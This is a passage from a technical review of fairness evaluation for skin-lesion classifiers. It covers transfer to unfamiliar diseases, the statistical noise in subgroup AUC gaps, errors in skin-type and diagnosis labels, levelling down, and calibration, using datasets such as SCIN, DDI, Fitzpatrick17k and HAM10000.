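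The test for the effect of unfamiliar diseases used SCIN, a collection of 6,517 images from 3,061 American patients with a wide range of skin tones. Most of these patients had rashes, infections or other conditions that are not tumours. The scores are balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for each class. The DDI column gives the difference between the best and worst of three skin-tone groups.

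| Network | Familiar tumours | SCIN | SCIN, ten examples per category | Gap on DDI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer classifier | 0.62 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| DermLIP | 0.52 | 0.36 | 0.41 | 0.14 |
| MONET | 0.52 | 0.34 | 0.39 | 0.10 |
| DINOv3 | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.18 |

The cancer classifier was the best on familiar tumours and the worst on SCIN. Guessing among SCIN's seven categories would score 0.14, so the classifier's features were almost useless there. A second test, which compared features directly without a classifier, had a similar result. For each image, Kunwor and colleagues found the ten images with the most similar features and counted how many shared its diagnosis. For the cancer classifier, this share was 42 percentage points above chance on familiar tumours but only 6 points above on SCIN, where DermLIP's share was 23 points above. Training on a narrow set of diseases had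 probably made the network discard details that help distinguish eczema from a fungal infection.

Kunwor and colleagues conclude that unfamiliar diseases matter more than skin tone. The evidence that unfamiliar diseases matter is strong, but their effect cannot be compared directly with that of skin tone. The DDI task has two classes, the tumour task eight and the SCIN task seven, so a loss of 0.14 is not equivalent across them. The DDI gaps are also weak evidence about skin tone because each group had only 55 to 77 test images. Three groups with identical true accuracy would typically differ by about 0.11 by chance. The worst-served group also varied by model, from the lightest for the cancer classifier to the darkest for DINOv3.

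On DDI, three older classifiers all had a lower AUC on dark skin, while the four newer sets of features did not give consistently worse results on it. Kunwor and colleagues trained the logistic regression on DDI's own images, so their test is closer to the 2022 fine-tuning experiment, which also removed the gap, than to the original test of unmodified classifiers. In both cases, the training data included labelled examples from every skin-tone group.

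For DermLIP and MONET, ten labelled examples per SCIN category worked at least as well as the full training set. A clinic could collect that many for its own common conditions without much difficulty. The same examples did not improve the cancer classifier, so the starting network mattered more than the number of local labels.

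## How reliable the measured subgroup gaps are

Many of the gaps reported so far rest on a few dozen patients with cancer, and some on fewer than ten. With so few patients, chance can produce differences as large as those between training methods. Label errors make the gaps even less reliable, because the labels determine who belongs to a subgroup and which lesions count as cancer.

### Six cancers in a test set

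A random tenth of the 16,012 Fitzpatrick17k images that Zong and colleagues use includes about 64 of type VI skin, about six of them malignant. The standard error of an AUC is the typical distance between the measured value and the true one. Hanley and McNeil's approximation for it, from 1982, is

$$SE^2 = \frac{A(1-A) + (n_+-1)(Q_1-A^2) + (n_--1)(Q_2-A^2)}{n_+\,n_-},$$

where $A$ is the true AUC and $n_+$ and $n_-$ count the malignant and other images. $Q_1 = A/(2-A)$ is the probability that two random malignant images both outscore the same benign one, and $Q_2 = 2A^2/(1+A)$ is the probability that one malignant image outscores two benign ones. With a true AUC of 0.90, six malignant images and 58 others,

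$$SE^2 = \frac{0.09 + 5 \times 0.008 + 57 \times 0.043}{6 \times 58} = 0.0074,$$

so the standard error is 0.086. A model with a true AUC of 0.90 on type VI could easily score anywhere from 0.73 to 1. Group DRO and ERM differed by 0.007 in worst-group AUC on this dataset.

A comparison of two models on the same images is more precise than this suggests, because an unusually hard cancer lowers both scores. If the errors in the two AUCs have a correlation of 0.8, the standard error of the difference is 0.63 times that of a single AUC, or 0.054, which is still far too large. Averaging over several training runs doesn't help much if the runs share a test set, since every score depends on the same six cancers. Reducing the standard error to 0.01 would take about 435 malignant images of type VI, and the whole dataset has 61.

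Taking the worst of several groups adds a second problem. Suppose a model has a true AUC of 0.90 in every group, and each measured AUC has an independent standard error of 0.03. The expected results depend on how many groups there are:

| Groups | Lowest AUC | Highest AUC | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.883 | 0.917 | 0.034 |
| 6 | 0.862 | 0.938 | 0.076 |
| 18 | 0.845 | 0.955 | 0.109 |

This model is perfectly fair, yet its worst-group AUC falls as the number of groups rises. Kumar and colleagues' worst-group scores were probably so low partly because they took the minimum over 18 subgroups. The same noise affects model selection, so the checkpoint with the best worst-group validation AUC ranks first partly by chance.

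The same reasoning suggests that Zong and colleagues did not score the six skin types separately. With their test counts, a fair model with an AUC of 0.915 on every type would show an average gap of roughly 0.11, three times the 0.037 they report for ERM. If they merged the types into I–III and IV–VI, a fair model would show a gap of about 0.025, which is much closer to the reported figure. The FairDi paper, whose ERM scores appear to come from this benchmark, divides the types this way. The darker group would then have about 53 malignant test images, and its AUC would have a standard error of about 0.03. This would be far more reliable than a measurement based on six cancers, but it would reveal little about type VI, which would make up only an eighth of the group.

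### The gap a fair model would show

Because a gap can't be negative, zero is the wrong value to compare it with. Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026), in *FRAME*, replace zero with the gap that chance alone would produce. They give every group the model's overall AUC, $\hat A$, and draw a simulated score for each group $j$ from a normal distribution centred on $\hat A$, with the standard error above for that group's own numbers of diseased and healthy images. The simulated gap is

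$$G = \max_j A_j - \min_j A_j,$$

and its average over 2,000 rounds is the fair-model reference. The share of simulated gaps at least as large as the observed one serves as a p-value.

For skin, they trained a simple classifier on the features of nine pretrained networks, using images from DDI, Fitzpatrick17k and ISIC 2019. These are the median AUC gaps:

| Attribute | Observed gap | Fair-model reference | Networks with a significant gap |
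|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.068 | 0.023 | 9 of 9 |
| Skin type, three groups | 0.072 | 0.037 | 0 of 9 |
| Sex | 0.006 | 0.007 | 0 of 9 |

The age and skin-type gaps are about the same size, but only the age gap is clearly more than noise. The skin-type result doesn't show that the networks are fair. The observed gap was twice the reference, and the nine results that found no clear difference are not independent, because every network was tested on the same patients.

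Lotfinia and colleagues also applied the first step to published results, including the 2022 tests on DDI. The table compares skin types I–II with V–VI.

| | AUC gap | Expected by chance | Sensitivity gap | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelDerm | 0.09 | 0.053 | 0.29 | 0.081 |
| DeepDerm | 0.11 | 0.054 | 0.46 | 0.084 |
| HAM10000 network | 0.15 | 0.052 | 0.04 | 0.039 |
| Dermatologists | 0.13 | 0.050 | 0.44 | 0.076 |

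None of the AUC gaps is significant after correction for the number of comparisons. The sensitivity gaps are significant for ModelDerm, DeepDerm and the dermatologists. The best-known evidence that skin classifiers fail on dark skin is therefore solid for missed cancers at a fixed threshold but much weaker for the ability to rank lesions. A fair model would show an AUC gap as large as the HAM10000 network's only about one time in 40, so someone who had set out to test only that network would have called the gap significant.

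The pattern recurs across 89 published gaps from nine studies. Of the 53 gaps in sensitivity or false positive rate, 40 were significant, compared with one of the 36 gaps in AUC. In 22 cases the reference was larger than the reported gap. The AUC result is less damning than it sounds because 20 of the 36 gaps come from a single study that had itself concluded there was no added discrimination.

A non-significant gap is also weak evidence of fairness when groups are small. Lotfinia and colleagues simulated studies in which one group's true AUC was 0.10 lower than the others', with 25 to 400 diseased images per group. In the typical setting, the standard test detected the difference 71% of the time. A more cautious version, which makes fewer assumptions about how the scores are distributed, detected it 37% of the time. The standard test can also raise false alarms, and in the worst setting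 with truly equal groups it found a difference in 31% of simulated studies instead of the expected 5%.

### Who counts as dark-skinned

All these calculations treat the group labels as correct. Shah, Sankhe and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Impact of Skin Tone Label Granularity on the Performance and Fairness* that the Fitzpatrick scale does not measure skin colour. A patient's type stays the same for life, even though sun exposure changes the tone that a camera records. The original scale had no categories for dark skin, and critics say it still divides light skin more finely than dark skin.

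Annotators who judge Fitzpatrick skin type from a photograph will often be off by one type, and such errors distort the results most for the rarest type. Suppose they label a tenth of Fitzpatrick17k's type V images as VI and a tenth of its type VI images as V. Type V is 2.4 times as common, so 21% of the images labelled VI would really show type V. If the model does worse on type VI than on type V, this mixing makes the measured gap between them too small.

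Computing skin tone from the pixels avoids the annotator. The individual typology angle, which Kinyanjui and colleagues used in 2019, is

$$\text{ITA} = \arctan\!\left(\frac{L^* - 50}{b^*}\right) \times \frac{180}{\pi},$$

where $L^*$ is the lightness of the skin and $b^*$ its yellowness. Skin with $L^* = 65$ and $b^* = 15$ has an angle of 45°. If a dimmer room lowers the recorded lightness to 58, the angle falls to 28°, which on the usual cut-offs takes the patient from light skin to the edge of tan. The measure is consistent, but in an ordinary photograph it measures the lighting as well as the patient.

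The measured gaps also depend on how many groups researchers use. In the random-split test by Groh and colleagues in 2021, accuracy was 28.9% on type V and 15.5% on type VI, the lowest of the six types. Combining these two types, weighted by their shares of the dataset, gives an accuracy of about 25%, compared with 23% for types III–IV and 16% for I–II. The darkest skin therefore has the lowest accuracy when there are six groups but the highest when there are three. Finer groups can reveal a problem that coarser ones hide, but each has fewer cancers, so the problem is harder to tell from noise.

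Shah and colleagues tested how grouping skin types more coarsely affects training. They combined images from Fitzpatrick17k and DDI, and trained each network on 165 images, either from one pair of skin types or from a mixture. On new images of types I–II, a network trained on those types had an AUC of 0.87, compared with 0.84 for one trained on types I–IV together. On types III–IV, merging lowered the AUC from 0.89 to 0.86, but the difference was not significant.

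Shah and colleagues attribute this to the coarser labels. A simpler explanation is that both training sets had 165 images, so the merged one contained fewer images of types I–II. Their test sets had 50 images per group, and although they averaged over 20 random splits, the splits drew on the same small collection. The direction of the gap is also unsettled, since training on equal numbers from all three groups gave an AUC of 0.83 for types I–II and 0.93 for types V–VI.

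### What counts as cancer

Studies differ in which diseases they count as malignant. Zong and colleagues count basal cell carcinoma as benign in HAM10000, while Lotfinia and colleagues count it as malignant in ISIC 2019, a larger collection that includes the HAM10000 images. In the part of Fitzpatrick17k that Shah and colleagues use, the only malignant diagnoses are basal and squamous cell carcinoma, and melanoma is missing.

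Coding basal cell carcinoma as benign can change an AUC as much as switching training methods does. The 514 basal cell carcinomas are about 6% of the images that the benchmark treats as benign in HAM10000. If a network correctly scored them as high as the recorded cancers, each recorded cancer would outscore one of them half the time instead of 95% of the time, and the network's AUC would drop by $0.06 \times 0.45 = 0.027$. Group DRO's lead over ERM for age in that benchmark was 0.025. A network can avoid this drop by learning the benchmark's coding. Because basal cell carcinoma is much more common in older people, the coding distorts the AUC more for some age groups than for others.

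Wrong diagnoses matter most where cancers are few. They are a risk in Fitzpatrick17k because no biopsies are known to support its labels. Suppose one of the six "malignant" type VI images in a test set shows a harmless lesion, and the network scores it like any other benign one. If the AUC against the five real cancers is 0.90, the measured AUC is $(5 \times 0.90 + 0.50)/6 = 0.83$. This one wrong label lowers the AUC by ten times the difference between ERM and Group DRO.

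Duplicates affect the groups unequally too. *When Annotation Patterns Are Learned* looks at 3,230 images from Fitzpatrick17k with detailed annotations. Removing near-duplicates cut the images of light skin by 23%, from 1,524 to 1,176, and those of dark skin by 43%, from 424 to 242. If the rest of the dataset is similar, the dark-skinned sample is even smaller than it looks. A random split would also leave proportionally more copies of training images in the test set for dark skin, which could raise the score for that group and hide a real gap.

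The same study shows that what annotators record can depend on the patient's skin tone. Dermatologists had marked which of 48 visible signs, such as redness or scaling, each image showed. A logistic regression for each sign, with a separate baseline for every disease, compared dark and light skin only within the same disease. The odds of a redness label were 0.17 times as high on dark skin as on light skin. If 60% of light-skinned patients with some disease had the label, about 20% of dark-skinned patients with that disease would have it. The odds of a label for increased pigmentation were 6.2 times as high on dark skin. Raised bumps and scaling, which don't depend on colour, showed no clear difference.

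Redness is harder to see on dark skin, so the annotators probably missed some of it. The study could not confirm this because captions that other dermatologists wrote from the same photographs gave too few usable images. Switching to Fitzpatrick17k's second set of skin-type labels, which came from a different labelling company, changed the odds ratio for increased pigmentation from 6.2 to 9.9, but the direction of the association stayed the same for every sign.

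A network trained on these annotations reproduced the pattern on new images, with an odds ratio of 0.25 for redness. Three standard tools for finding label errors were worse at finding possibly missed redness than a rule based only on how often the disease usually has that label. The tools rely on a model's prediction differing from the label, and this model had learned the same pattern as the labels. These labels are for visible signs, and nobody has shown that the malignancy labels have the same fault. If they did, a network that repeated the annotators' mistakes would score well, and neither the subgroup AUCs nor the losses used in Group DRO would reflect the harm, because both are calculated from the same labels.

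### Closing a gap by doing worse

Even a perfectly measured gap can close because the model gets worse for the better-served group. Zietlow and colleagues found this levelling down in large image networks. Zong and colleagues found that methods aimed at parity often made performance worse for both groups as the gap shrank.

Large networks are prone to this because they already classify nearly all their training images correctly. A penalty on the difference between groups can then do little to improve results for the worse-served group, but it can always add errors for the other group. *Responsible Quantum Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2026), a fairness audit, makes the related point that a method can shrink the AUC gap while shifting the errors towards missed disease, and that the gap alone would not show this shift.

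Max-min fairness does not reward levelling down, because harming the better-served group does not raise the worst group's score, but it still permits that harm. Suppose a model's AUC goes from 0.92 to 0.82 for one group and from 0.800 to 0.805 for the other. The new model is fairer by the max-min standard, although one group has lost 20 times what the other gained. With test sets of the usual size, the gain of 0.005 could easily be noise while the loss of 0.10 is real. A rule that discards models that are worse for every group would not exclude the new model, because it is better for one group. Readers can judge the trade-off only if a study reports the change for each group.

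Training with a max-min objective also does not guarantee better performance for the worst-performing group on new patients. Lotfinia and colleagues applied nine fairness methods to chest X-ray models. Group DRO narrowed the AUC gap between racial groups by a median of 0.004 and lowered the overall AUC by 0.091. Retraining the networks with a different random seed changed the gap by more, 0.012. Reporting only the gap would have made Group DRO look like a small improvement. However, the experiment was an unfavourable test of Group DRO because it trained only a final layer on fixed features, and such a large loss of AUC suggests poor settings.

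### What AUC leaves out

AUC depends only on the order of the scores, but a doctor who refers everyone above a threshold, or who tells a patient that the risk is 10%, relies on the values of the scores.

Dominique, Lam and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Calibration in Algorithmic Fairness Benchmarking*, audited the three best entries in ISIC's 2020 melanoma challenge and a plain ERM network. The winning entry combines 90 trained networks. They tested the models on the challenge's test set (10,982 images, 261 melanomas) and on PROVE-AI, a set from a New York cancer centre (603 images, 95 melanomas). For each model and test set, they counted the false positives at a threshold that caught about 95% of the melanomas.

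| Model | AUC, challenge | False positives, challenge | AUC, PROVE-AI | False positives, PROVE-AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First place | 0.949 | 3,157 | 0.850 | 303 |
| Second place | 0.949 | 2,469 | 0.819 | 375 |
| Third place | 0.953 | 2,294 | 0.704 | 457 |
| ERM | 0.866 | 5,864 | 0.735 | 445 |

The first two entries have the same AUC on the challenge data, but at 95% sensitivity the winner flags 688 more healthy lesions. AUC averages over all thresholds, whereas the number of false alarms at 95% sensitivity depends on the few melanomas that a model scores lowest. On PROVE-AI the order reversed, and the third-place entry had a lower AUC than ERM. Because the researchers set a new threshold on each test set, these figures don't show how many cancers a clinic would miss if it kept the old threshold.

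A shared threshold can also treat groups differently even when their AUCs match. The third-place entry had an AUC of 0.952 for women and 0.953 for men on the challenge data. At the common threshold, it detected 91% of melanomas in women and 97% in men, and correctly classified 81% of other lesions in women and 77% in men as not melanoma. Its scores evidently ran lower for women. The difference in sensitivity could be chance, since there were only 90 melanomas in women, but the difference in false alarms is less likely to be, since it was measured on thousands of lesions.

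Dominique and colleagues used a three-step test to look for groups whose predicted risks were poorly calibrated, without listing the groups in advance.

1. Train small models to predict how far the network's risk estimate is from the true rate, using age, sex, the site of the lesion, the hospital and the network's own features.
2. On other images, add up the actual differences between outcome and estimate, giving more weight to images where the small models expect a large error.
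3. Compare the total with totals simulated for a perfectly calibrated network.

On the challenge data, the winning entry overestimated risk far more than it underestimated it, with test statistics of 127 and 8. Age was the patient characteristic most closely tied to the errors. The challenge ranked entries by AUC, so entrants had no incentive to produce accurate probabilities. Every test rejected perfect calibration, but this means little on its own, because the tests allowed no tolerance and a large enough dataset makes even a trivial error detectable. Skin type was not a strong factor on PROVE-AI, but this result can't be extended to dark skin, because the set has only 22 images of type IV and none of types V or VI.

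Balancing the training data can itself spoil calibration. If resampling makes malignant and benign images equally common in a group whose true malignancy rate is $\pi_g$, a network that can recognise the group will learn

$$\text{scored odds} = \text{true odds} \times \frac{1-\pi_g}{\pi_g}.$$

In HAM10000, as the benchmark codes it, the malignancy rate is 0.4% in the youngest age band and 32.1% in the oldest. If a patient from each band has a lesion with a 10% chance of being malignant, the younger patient would score 0.97 after balancing and the older one 0.19. Balancing doesn't change the ranking within each age band, so each band's AUC stays the same, but a single threshold of 0.5 would flag nearly every young patient with a slightly suspicious lesion and miss many cancers in older patients. A developer who knows each patient's age can use a formula to reverse this shift. Group DRO distorts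 the scores in a similar way, but its weights change during training, so no simple formula can undo the distortion.

Correcting the scores after training means choosing between kinds of fairness. When Lotfinia and colleagues gave each racial group its own threshold in their chest X-ray models, the sensitivity gap shrank by 0.075 but the calibration gap grew by 0.016. Recalibrating each group separately shrank the calibration gap by 0.077 but widened the sensitivity gap by 0.091. The median change in the AUC gap was zero in both cases. Where a disease is rarer in one group, accurate risk estimates will usually be lower for that group, even for members who have the disease, so a smaller share of them will reach a shared threshold.
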